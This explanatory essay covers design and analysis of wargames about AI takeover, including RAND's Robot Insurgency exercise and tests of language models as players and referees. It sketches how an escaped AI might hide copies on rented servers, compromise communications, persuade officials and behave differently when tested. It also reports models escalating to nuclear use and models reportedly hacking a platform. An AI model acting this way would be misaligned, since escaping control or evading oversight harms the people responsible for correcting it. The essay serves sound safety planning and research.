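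The referees in a white cell can challenge each other, and one can track earlier rulings while another deals with the current one. But referees from the same small field may simply agree with one another, and the players may mistake this agreement for neutrality. A white cell for an AI takeover exercise would do better with people from different fields, such as an AI researcher, a former official and someone who runs data centres.

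Players can help judge a move by arguing over its odds. In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, a player gives reasons why an action should succeed, and opponents give reasons why it should not. The referee then assigns a probability and rolls dice. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes this as a way to systematise open adjudication, in which participants settle outcomes by discussion, and reports that the US Army War College has used it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" for a different procedure, in which referees use a table to score an action by the resources behind it.

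The method suits subjects that the players may know better than the referee. A cybersecurity specialist can explain why a shutdown order would take three days instead of three hours, and the note-taker can record the reasoning as well as the result. But a confident speaker can move the odds with a weak argument, and arguing takes time. To save time, OpAnalytics suggests limiting each player to their three best reasons, or having one player list the pros and the others summarise the cons.

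Fixed rules treat every group alike, so they matter most when organisers want to compare groups. They also let players plan, because a team that knows the odds can weigh a risk. Tom Mouat, who heads the British military's school for wargaming and simulation, ends a talk with the engineer F. W. Lanchester's argument for simple models, which is that a model that copies the world too closely repeats the mysteries it should unravel (Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*). A simple rule is also easier to criticise, since anyone can read it. But someone still has to choose the numbers. A rule under which AI safety research succeeds on a die roll of 5 or 6 contains a claim about how hard safety is, and players are less likely to question a rule than a person's judgement.

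For the same reason, a computer would not remove the bias. In War on the Rocks, writers from the US Naval War College argued that more technology, including computerised adjudication, does not necessarily make a wargame more rigorous. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* likewise concludes that some games will still need human adjudicators, though with better tools. Some organisers are now trying language models as referees, which raises separate problems.

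RAND largely avoids adjudication because it writes the second turn of its Day After exercises in advance. The Endgame, an AI game for about 40 players that D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, was at the other extreme. It tracked no resources, so a team could declare that it was launching a cyberattack or releasing a new model, and the game master decided what happened. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's 2026 account of the test, reports that players could not tell what the game master would allow. The team playing the public tried to launch some sort of coup against the US government, and the game ended without resolving it. A commenter who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures game wished that both had given accurate responses to players' creative strategies, instead of quick rulings limited by the game master's time.

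A mixture of these methods is probably best for AI takeover exercises. Fixed rules can cover events that recur every turn, such as research, and argued odds can cover the two or three moves that could decide the game. The facilitator can judge the rest. Intelligence Rising comes close to this, but its facilitators judge many of the decisive moves alone.

### An invented move, judged twice

In an invented example, copies of an escaped AI are running on rented computers in several countries. The US team uses a policy action to order every American cloud company to shut down suspect machines within 24 hours.

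The US team says this should work because a few companies own most of the relevant machines, the AI's developer can help them recognise the copies, and the President has declared an emergency. The player in charge of the AI answers that the copies have had ten days to prepare, that some have disguised themselves as ordinary business software, and that the cloud companies will hesitate to cut off hospitals.

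The referee finds the US team slightly more convincing and gives the order a 60 percent chance of success, so a roll of 1 to 6 on a ten-sided die will mean it works. The roll is 5. The facilitator announces that the companies have removed the copies from American machines, causing a day of disruption. Some copies survive abroad, so the President uses the next turn to ask other governments to act, and China asks for access to advanced chips in return.

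Now suppose another referee has seen large companies respond to emergencies and expects them to stall. This referee gives the order a 40 percent chance, so only a roll of 1 to 4 succeeds and the same 5 fails. The companies shut down some of the wrong machines, two hospital networks go offline, and the surviving copies learn that the government is hunting them. In the next turn, Congress demands an end to the shutdowns while the AI player looks for somewhere safer to hide. The same move and the same roll have now led to a domestic political crisis.

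Both referees' odds were reasonable, and they differed by only 20 percentage points. Given the same roll, the referees would disagree about the result only on a 5 or 6, or one time in five. But a game contains many rulings. If they differed this much on each of ten important moves, the chance that they would reach the same result on all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The referees also decide what success and failure look like, whatever the dice show. A different referee could have let the order fail without taking any hospitals offline.

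Organisers can reduce this problem with little extra work by asking two people to write down odds separately before the roll and using the average. They can also note every roll that would have gone the other way under either person's odds alone. In the debrief, the players can discuss how the story might have continued if the closest of these rolls had gone the other way.

Removing the dice would not solve the problem, because the referee would then have to choose a single outcome, which would hide the uncertainty. Dice also represent the role of chance in real events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running many games taught them to respect arbitrary factors. They compare a die roll to Cold War incidents in which one person's decision, such as that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, probably prevented a nuclear conflict.

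### Playing something smarter than yourself

A human plays the AI, and no referee can correct for that. A military officer can play an enemy general fairly well because both are human and have had similar training, but nobody can work out what a much more intelligent being would do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The designer who wrote about The Endgame says the hardest question in the game is how to model the AI.

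The AI becomes harder to play credibly as the session goes on. In the opening rounds of the AI Futures game, it is a superhuman programmer but not yet superhuman at everything, so a well-informed person can play it with some credibility. By the last rounds, it is supposed to outthink everyone in the room. Organisers should therefore trust the early turns more than the ending, even though people tend to remember and repeat the ending.

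One remedy is to have a team play the AI. Several people can check each other's plans and talk to several other players at once, which partly imitates an AI running as many copies. The Endgame had a three-person AI team, though some testers were unsure whether it represented a superintelligence or humans misusing powerful models. A commenter on the designer's account suggested letting an online audience play the AI, because a crowd could take in and produce far more than the human players. But a crowd is only faster and more knowledgeable than one person. Its members also argue, leak information and lose interest, so using a crowd builds in the assumption that an AI's copies would do the same.

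The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game about AI takeover, goes further and has all the players play the AI. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes its starter scenario, in which they control a game-playing AGI in an unfamiliar game called "Reality", where the score is based on expressions of human happiness. This lets the whole group think through how a system with a strange goal might reason, but it is less useful for studying governments because no one plays them.

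The facilitator can also give the AI player extra information, such as the other teams' secret moves or the odds of an action before the player commits to it. A person of ordinary intelligence then makes far better decisions. Revealing secret moves is realistic if the AI has broken into everyone's communications. But it assumes from the start that nobody can communicate securely, and secure communication may be one of the things the organisers want to study. A fairer version makes the AI player spend an action to break into each channel and gives the defenders a chance to stop it.

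The facilitator can also rule that the AI player achieves an aim, such as taking control of a cloud company, without asking how. A beginner at chess can similarly predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to name the moves. That prediction is safe because grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times. AIs have no such record against governments, so the facilitator has to guess how far intelligence alone can take the AI against physical limits, slow institutions and people who refuse to cooperate. If the AI's successes come from the facilitator, a takeover at the end is weak evidence about whether takeover is possible.

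The designer's proposal for a new version of The Endgame combines several of these ideas. The AI players would begin as spectators and gain abilities as the companies released better models. Their current abilities would be secret, because much of the fear about AI is that it could catch people unprepared. By about the sixth level, they would be almost unstoppable unless the whole world dropped everything to fight them. The game would be tense, and the danger would depend on the companies' decisions. But the designer has already chosen the level at which humanity loses, so the game could only show whether players recognise the danger in time.

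Persuasion is especially hard to simulate. A referee can rule that a cyberattack worked, but the target of persuasion is a person at the table, who can say no. If the facilitator tells the President's player that an AI adviser has changed the President's mind, the player loses control of the role at the most important moment. Otherwise, the AI is only as persuasive as the person playing it. One compromise is to let the AI player change the advice other players receive, for example by rewriting their briefings, but leave the final decisions to them.

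If the AI player gets no special help, the AI in the game is probably weaker than a real superintelligence would be. A human defeat then deserves more weight than a human victory, because the humans lost even to a weaker opponent. This argument no longer holds if the AI player is granted successes.

A human playing the AI may also act too dramatically. According to War on the Rocks, games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. An AI that wanted to survive might do nothing suspicious for years while people came to depend on it. A player who knows the session ends at five o'clock has no reason to wait that long, so the game is likely to show an earlier and more visible takeover attempt than a patient AI would make. Organisers can weaken this incentive by not telling players which round is the last, and by letting the AI player win by still being trusted at the end.

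## Using language models as players and referees

Organisers have begun to try language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as both players and referees. A model can play the same game hundreds of times overnight, while a person playing the AI can play only one game in an afternoon and knows when the session ends.

### Four jobs

A language model can play as a team, referee the moves, write the scenario beforehand or take notes during play. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, in which staff tested models on applying the rules, helping players, running a faction alone and writing scenarios. According to War Room, the US Army War College uses models to write detailed scenarios. A conference talk summarised in ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) proposed that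 models could summarise the players' discussions in real time and pick out the key decisions.

A note-taker's mistakes are the easiest to catch because someone can compare the summary with a recording. Mistakes in a scenario or in a referee's rulings are harder to catch because players accept the scenario's premises and treat the rulings as facts in the game.

Snow Globe, a program from the technology investment firm In-Q-Tel, can do most of these jobs. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel ran with the CIA in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant that had a set temperament, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. Three quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. The sample is tiny, and some players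 apparently did not answer, since three quarters of six is not a whole number.

Brennan and colleagues also argue that a model's tendency to make things up is an advantage in a wargame, because a referee has to invent events that nobody planned. This works well for imaginary countries, but in an exercise on AI takeover, where the players may need real technical facts, a plausible invention could mislead them.

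Organisers are interested in models mainly because good players are scarce and expensive. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* opens with an imagined Pentagon wargame to which four-star generals and undersecretaries were invited, but nearly all the players are substitutes. Models also make it affordable to run a game many times. If half of a model's games end in a takeover, the margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points either way with 10 games, 11 with 80 and 3 with 1,000. But this margin covers only chance, and running more games won't correct any bias the model has towards takeover stories.

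### Splitting the referee's job

If one model both judges a move and describes the result, it may choose whichever outcome makes the best story. One design avoids this by having one model judge the move, a random draw decide the outcome, and a second model describe it. Suppose the company that built the escaped AI in the earlier example asks its rivals for their tools for detecting copies of the AI.

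The first model receives the rules, the state of the world and the move. It returns a list of possible outcomes with weights that add up to 100, but does not pick one.

| Outcome | Weight | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals share their tools at once | 40 | 1–40 |
| They agree, but the tools arrive a week late | 30 | 41–70 |
| They refuse | 20 | 71–90 |
| They share the tools, and the AI learns how they work | 10 | 91–100 |

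Ordinary software then draws a number from 1 to 100, because language models are poor at choosing at random. Here it draws 93, which selects the last outcome. The software passes only that outcome to the second model, which writes the news for the players: an engineer put the tools on a shared server that one of the copies could already read. This becomes part of the state of the world at the start of the next turn.

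The organisers now have a record of every outcome the first model listed and the probability it gave each one. They can return to this turn, draw again and play out the story in which the rivals refused. However, an outcome missing from the list cannot be drawn. The second model also wrote that a copy has access to the shared server, which no player or rule had established. A human facilitator should therefore check both the list and the news before the players see anything.

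The probabilities a referee model assigns may be unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how leading models choose in nuclear scenarios, reports that answers varied from run to run, and with the framing and order of the options. A referee model with the same fault might give the AI a 10 percent chance of learning about the tools when that outcome is listed last, and 25 percent when it is listed first. Organisers can ask several times with the order shuffled and average the results. They can also combine models from different companies, although these were trained on much of the same text and may share a bias.

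People who evaluate AI face a similar problem, because they often use one model to grade another's answers. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies traditional wargame adjudication to this kind of grading and treats the judge as a dominant player, much as Downes-Martin treated human referees.

### Tests of models as players

Early results were discouraging. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated international crises, and all five escalated.

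Lamparth, Corso and colleagues then compared models with people in detail in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams, which played advisers to the US President in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. A US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions across the two moves.

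GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team and its discussion. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched people less well. These figures may overstate the similarity, because an action counted as a match if a statistical test found no significant difference, and such a test can miss small differences when there are only 48 human teams.

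The simulated discussions were worse than the choices. Lamparth and colleagues describe the tone of the discussions as a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the researchers added the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The method is still useful because it gave humans and models the same briefing and options.

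In a November 2025 game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute, 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform under naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the model had to weigh Russian priorities, the influence of different institutions and a penalty for escalation before announcing a single national decision. The gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors.

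The model played well enough to divide the allies. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN, banned Arctic crude exports and released staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. Some players wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this mix of pressure and deniability realistic.

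They also found the model too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and one expert remarked that logic and restraint are not always associated with the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the text such models are trained on. The model also made factual errors. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms on gas shipments, though Russia makes no such shipments.

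Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not fix the design's main weakness, which is that no human team played Russia for comparison. The reviewers could judge whether the moves looked like ones Russia would make, but not whether human specialists would have done better.

Two tests from 2026 produced different results on how readily models escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they could remember being deceived. Payne reports that they produced some 760,000 words of strategic reasoning. No model chose to accommodate its opponent, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games.

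League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from their own game about two nuclear states with a border dispute. In the first version, the model players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the designers gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the designers gave Red an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

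League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell why their results differed from Payne's. Their players wrote free-form moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first had no assigned goals. Still, if nuclear use had been 95 percent likely in each run, three peaceful runs in a row would have happened about once in 8,000 attempts. The design of the game clearly mattered, though nobody yet knows which part. A report that "AI escalates" in wargames is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the designers told the AI to achieve.

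Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever run a matrix game as an expert does. Human players have grudges and favourites, forget things, and know far less than a model, and Cohen thinks these failings help make a game resemble a real crisis. An organiser could write a grudge or a poor memory into the prompt, but Lamparth's results with sociopathic players are a reason to check whether this changes the model's play. Doubting that models will ever match an expert also seems too strong, given how much the technology has changed since 2024.

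### Five ways a model's game can mislead

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that the quality of play is not the only problem with using language models in open-ended wargames, because a model's text can determine both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulated world as a result. They name five ways this can go wrong, and the games above include examples of most of them.

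Decision laundering makes a choice by the designer or the model look like a finding of the exercise. In the Arctic game, the prompt penalised escalation, and Russia stayed below the threshold of war. An official who cited the game as evidence that Russia would show restraint would be mistaking an effect of the prompt for evidence about Russia.

Adjudication opacity means that nobody can establish why the referee ruled as it did. Suppose a model rules that a cloud company ignored a shutdown order because its lawyers objected. The players cannot tell whether the model weighed the legal position or just produced a likely sentence. Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly, because its explanation may not reflect what led to the ruling.

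Role collapse occurs when characters who should differ begin to act alike. In-Q-Tel's staff saw something close to this in an early test of Snow Globe, when assistants they had tailored to individual players behaved in surprisingly similar ways. The small model they were using also drifted towards diplomacy whatever character it was assigned. In a takeover exercise, cooperation would look too easy if the President, the laboratory chief and the rogue AI all reasoned like the same helpful assistant.

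Escalation-through-adjudication is when the referee makes the crisis worse without any player choosing to. For example, if the President orders a limited shutdown and the narrating model adds deaths in a Chinese hospital, China's player has to respond to an attack that nobody ordered. A reader who sees only the ending will attribute the escalation to the players.

The last problem is that the model lacks strategic imagination and offers only familiar moves. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which had no clear connection to any Russian aim. A model asked to invent an AI takeover may likewise reuse plots from published scenarios and science fiction, in which case even thousands of runs would produce only variations on the same few stories.

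Matlin and Riedl conclude that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check it. For a takeover exercise, it might contain the exact prompts and model versions, every ruling, results from a second referee model and a comparison with human groups. It would also have to state which decisions the results may support. Matlin and Riedl argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish that a system is safe enough in this sense. A wargame cannot establish it either, because it can expose failures but cannot prove that there are none.

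This is a higher standard than anyone applies to human exercises, which also have opaque referees and designers who favour certain conclusions. Some extra caution is reasonable, because one model can repeat the same error across thousands of games, and the number of games makes the result look reliable. But the standard is hard to justify for a classroom game or a brainstorming session that won't inform policy.

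### Looking for more stories

The best case for using models is that they can help an organiser find possibilities that a planning team has missed. This use avoids most of these objections because it needs only a plausible story, which people can then examine for themselves. Players need to behave like real people if the organiser wants to know how likely a takeover is. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related argument that cheaper games would let more people take part and bring in more diverse ideas.

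The Arctic game offers some support. The model's legal claim was baseless but sounded plausible to the public, so the allies had to debate how to answer it. Real governments make baseless legal claims too, so the mistake gave the players a useful problem. On AI itself, *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, presents a simulated race between AI laboratories to explore how competition conflicts with safety promises and whether the rivals could reach a stable arrangement.

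Organisers can test whether models widen the range of scenarios. They could ask a human group and a model to list ways a pause agreement might break down, hide who wrote each item, and have specialists mark which items are plausible and new. If the model adds nothing new after the first 20 runs, another thousand will not help. Organisers should also avoid publishing the share of runs that ended in takeover, since readers will almost certainly mistake it for a probability.

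### Letting a model play the AI

Having a current model play the AI seems an obvious solution to the problem of humans playing machines. The model reads and writes faster than anyone at the table, and several copies can talk to different players at once. Some players in the Arctic game said the speed of the model's replies kept them under constant pressure. Officials could benefit from practising under this pressure even if the model's plans were poor.

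The session would also be evidence about that particular model. If an organiser gives it an ordinary job, such as helping a company with research, and it hides a dangerous result from the player in charge, safety researchers would want to know. Matlin and Riedl favour a similar use of wargames today, to stress-test models that might influence real decisions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie also argue in War on the Rocks that games played entirely by models can show how the models behave but little about a nuclear crisis under human control.

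It would be much weaker evidence about a future misaligned AI. A model told to put its own survival first, like Adler's character, is acting a part that the organiser wrote. If it seizes power, it may only be following those instructions well. To check this, an organiser could run the same session with and without the assigned goal, as League and Dawson did for Red.

Good behaviour would not be very reassuring either, because models can behave differently when a situation is presented as a game or a test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models in the study answered once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports a related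 effect. A model that cooperates with the humans throughout an exercise may therefore behave differently outside it.

In the study of nuclear strikes, the researchers gave every model the same nine rounds of history, asked for one decision in the tenth, and varied only the language of the prompt. An organiser could do something similar after a human session by giving several models the game's history up to just before the AI player's most important choice and varying only whether the prompt mentions a game. If the models' choices change, their restraint depends on the framing.

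A model player's access also needs limits. Cohen points to an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and asks how an organiser could trust such a system to keep a discussion confidential. An organiser can limit the harm a model could do by giving it only the messages its character would receive and no connection to any real system.

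## Turning notes into causal chains and decision points

Unlike a game between language models, which leaves a complete log, a session with people leaves only what somebody wrote down or recorded. The organisers turn those notes into an after-action report, which describes what happened and what they conclude from it. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency is a good example to follow step by step because Smith and colleagues explain who took the notes, who chose the findings and, for many of them, how many of the four runs they came up in.

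### What the note-taker records

RAND gives each session a dedicated note-taker, who listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are uncertainties that the players try to settle before they decide. Capabilities are tools, skills or powers they wish the government had, and playbooks are plans that officials write in advance for a particular kind of emergency. The note-taker also records needs that players only imply. For example, if the committee spends ten minutes guessing which power stations are exposed, it evidently needs a list of them.

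This catches needs that players are too busy to state, but it also mixes observation with interpretation. Readers of an after-action report should therefore check whether a statement describes what players did, what they said was needed, or what the analysts inferred. These notes from an invented session show the difference.

| Note | Kind of statement | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The committee recommends sending ships towards Taiwan | What players did | How this group would act on this information |
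| The Treasury Secretary's player asks for a backup payments system | What players said was needed | One participant's opinion, worth more if the player has worked at the Treasury |
| Doubt about China's role held up every other decision | What the analyst inferred | The analyst's reading of the session, which another analyst might not share |

Most of the Robot Insurgency findings are about what players said was needed. Smith and colleagues describe what participants discussed, wanted and worried about, but not what each of the four committees finally recommended to the President. The analysts also chose the key issues themselves. There is good evidence that players wanted a faster way to find out who was behind the attack, but it is an inference that this would matter most in a real crisis.

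### From the Los Angeles attack to a causal chain

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power in the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the government cannot tell who is responsible. It is considering military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems in case AI agents are involved. When the committee meets again, a week later in the scenario, it learns that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack.

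The RAND analysts who had watched the sessions later searched the notes for the judgements that the players' decisions depended on. Disagreement was a useful clue, because players often argued about the judgements that mattered. Another check is to ask whether a player would have recommended something else if they had believed something different. Someone who wants to confront China because they think China launched the attack would presumably drop the idea on learning that it hadn't. But the same player's recommendation to protect the power grid might not depend on who was responsible.

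The analysts found seven key issues. The first was who was responsible for the attack. Players in every run also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing made them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They wondered whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines, and which infrastructure to unplug before the attackers reached it. They had nothing better to work from, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. The last two issues were how the public would react and, in the second turn, what the AI agents wanted and how anyone could communicate with them.

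An analyst can connect such judgements into a causal chain, a sequence of events and choices in which each step helps bring about the next. For example, one possible chain runs as follows, with the source of each step in brackets:

1. The attack kills 26 people, and the government cannot tell who did it (the scenario).
2. The committee concludes that China is responsible (a judgement that players considered).
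3. The United States mobilises against China around Taiwan (a response that players described).
4. China refuses to help shut the AI agents out of the world's networks (an inference).
5. The agents spread further than they would have otherwise (an inference).

Step 2 looks like a decision point, a moment when different choices by one actor lead to clearly different outcomes. The exercise shows that a different judgement there would have changed what players recommended, but it cannot show that the outcome would have changed too. China had no player, so nobody had to decide whether to help. The second turn was prewritten, so the agents spread around the world whatever the committee did in the first. To test whether step 2 is a decision point, an organiser would need a game in which China has a player and the moves in one turn affect the next.

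Marking the source of every step takes little time and shows where a chain is weak. Without these labels, a reader could easily assume all five steps happened in the exercise.

### Why the culprit mattered so much

Players in all four runs discussed who was most likely to have launched the attack. Their preferred responses differed mainly in how they would treat China.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | China's place in it |
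|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking it for close cooperation against an AI. Preparing for war would give China a reason to suspect any American request for access to its networks. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because China might use the delay if it had launched the attack, and an AI could use that time to spread.

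Confronting China is incompatible with cooperating with it, but the responses to terrorists and a rogue AI are easier to combine, though RAND's summary of the exercise describes the responses to the different suspects as mutually incompatible. Both call for international cooperation that includes China, and a coalition formed against terrorists could act against the AI instead once the facts were clear. The committee therefore most urgently needed to find out whether China was responsible. If it wasn't, the committee could begin to cooperate before knowing which of the other suspects was.

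The committee also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and that, compared with cooperating, mobilising against China makes the outcome 10 points better if China is guilty and 30 points worse if the AI is. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability that China did it, mobilising is better only when 10*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 75 percent. An investigation that raises the committee's confidence that China did it from 40 to 60 percent should not change its decision. This is a reason to discuss before a crisis how much certainty each response requires, as well as paying for better ways to trace an attack.

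### No-regret options

The players also looked for what RAND calls "no-regret" responses, which are worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis turns out to be true. To find them, an analyst can ask whether each proposed response would be worth taking regardless of whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was behind the attack.

Players found several measures that would be useful no matter who was behind the attack. They could strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems, and isolate data centres that the attack might have compromised. They also wanted plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

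"No-regret" is a slightly misleading name, because these measures can do harm. Isolating the wrong data centre could cut off a hospital's records. Shutting down every robot and self-driving vehicle in the country might be a mistake whoever was responsible, if no further attack was coming. So each option has to make sense under the other uncertainties as well as for every suspect. Players also wanted to know whether an AI-driven attack was deliberate or an accident, which adds another explanation to check. A targeted measure that officials can quickly reverse is more likely to meet that standard than a sweeping one.

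A back channel with China arguably belongs among the no-regret options, though RAND does not include it there. Players in all four runs said in the second turn that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they thought setting up such a channel beforehand would help. It would also be useful if China had launched the attack, because the two governments would need some way to keep the conflict from growing. The channel would have to exist before the crisis, as would most of the stronger cyberdefences, because officials with only a week cannot rebuild the country's power controls, even if they may be able to disconnect a data centre.

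### Comparing the four runs

After the last session, the analysts compare the notes from all the runs and look for findings that recur. A simple way is to make a grid with a row for each finding and a column for each run. The totals for some of the Robot Insurgency findings would look like this.

| What the players raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 of 4 |
| Whether more attacks were coming | 4 of 4 |
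| Shutting down selected machines and systems | 4 of 4 |
| Attacking the rogue AI | 4 of 4 |
| Backup systems for critical infrastructure | 4 of 4 |
| How the public would respond | 2 of 4 |
| Communications that the AI had not compromised | 1 of 4 |

These totals do not measure importance. RAND withheld the culprit's identity and invited players to consider who was responsible, so every group was likely to discuss that question. Two groups discussed the public without being asked to. A topic that players bring up unprompted in two runs may reveal more about their concerns than one that the facilitator puts to all four. The analysts could add a column recording whether the briefing or the facilitator raised each topic before the players did.

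A finding from one run can also undermine recommendations from the others. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could no longer rely on ordinary calls and messages. Yet all four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. If the players in that run were right, these plans might fail within the first hour. Smith and colleagues write in their key takeaways that "many participants" thought secure communications and backup systems would be needed, which makes the point sound more widespread than it was. The point still deserves prominence because of the argument behind it.

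Analysts should record disagreements as carefully as shared concerns. Both groups that discussed the public wanted a plan for public messaging, but members of each group disagreed about what people should do. Some players thought civilians could help by destroying robots and other machines that might become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes might destroy equipment the country needed to recover. A report that says only that players wanted a messaging plan omits the hardest part of writing one, which is deciding what to ask people to do.

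### Backcasting from the deaths

Most of the session runs forwards, from an attack to a response. An organiser can also use backcasting, in which players work back from the outcome one step at a time and name who could have acted at each step, when, and what they would have needed to know.

A group might start from the deaths in Los Angeles and ask why nobody stopped the hijacked machines. Perhaps the machines had no off switch that worked after a hijacking. The group would then ask why the manufacturers had not installed one, and perhaps conclude that no government had required it and no customer had wanted to pay for it. A legislature or an industry body could require such a switch years before any attack.

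In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, players who were backcasting discussed putting shutdown switches in many kinds of networked products. They worried about security and civil rights, and were unsure whether the government could work with so many companies. Players also asked how a switch would work on a system that attackers had already compromised, and some suggested building it physically into the machine. A switch that works over the internet would also tempt attackers, because whoever controlled it could stop every vehicle at once.

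In backcasting, players know how the story ended, so they will naturally choose the measure that would have stopped that particular attack. To correct for this, the organiser can ask whether they would still pay for it if the next attack took a different form. Physical switches, for example, would help against hijacked trucks but not against an AI that was draining bank accounts.

### From a finding to a plan

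A finding becomes useful to a government when it leads to something a particular office can build, buy or write. To work towards this, RAND's analysts ask what information would have settled each key issue, what capability would have supplied or used that information, and what plan officials would need to use the capability quickly.

Players wanted to shut down dangerous machines but did not know which ones to choose. They lacked information about which machines were in use across the country and which were most vulnerable. They would also need the capability to work with the companies that make and operate the machines, including companies abroad, since the United States may have imported many of the robots. A playbook would set out which systems to switch off and how to do so without catastrophic effects on the people who depend on them. It would be worthless without that capability, because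 an official cannot order a selective shutdown of machines that nobody can locate or control.

Because players were uncertain about the culprit, they also wanted the government to be able to capture copies of an AI agent, study them quickly and work out where they came from. Smith and colleagues describe two possible ways to do this, a team inside the government or an arrangement with AI companies that could be activated at short notice. The exercise cannot show which would work better, because no companies took part. By contrast, in RAND's older exercises on attacks against computer networks, representatives of telecommunications and information systems companies played alongside senior national security officials, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

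Some requests are still far from being plans. In all four runs, players wanted to strike back at the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also suggested writing rules of engagement for fighting an autonomous system that exists mostly in cyberspace. These requests show that officials would want options, but not that any of them would work. An engineer would have to study whether a pulse weapon could stop software with copies around the world, and what else it would destroy.

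The natural next step is to run the exercise again with what players asked for. Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Other groups might receive a draft playbook and look for faults in it. If players who know the culprit in the first turn still cannot agree on a response, slow attribution was not the main obstacle. A rerun gives much stronger evidence than a list of requests because it shows whether the capability changes what people decide.

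Analysts can also check a finding against other kinds of evidence. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* combines observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research to develop actions for businesses and civil society, including ways to manage technical risks, make safety profitable and maintain public trust. In such a study, analysts can ask people who do the work whether an action suggested by an exercise is feasible.

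### RAND's other exercises

By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's first published report was on Two Moonshots. Girven named Robot Insurgency and another scenario, Cyber Surprise, as subjects of later reports.

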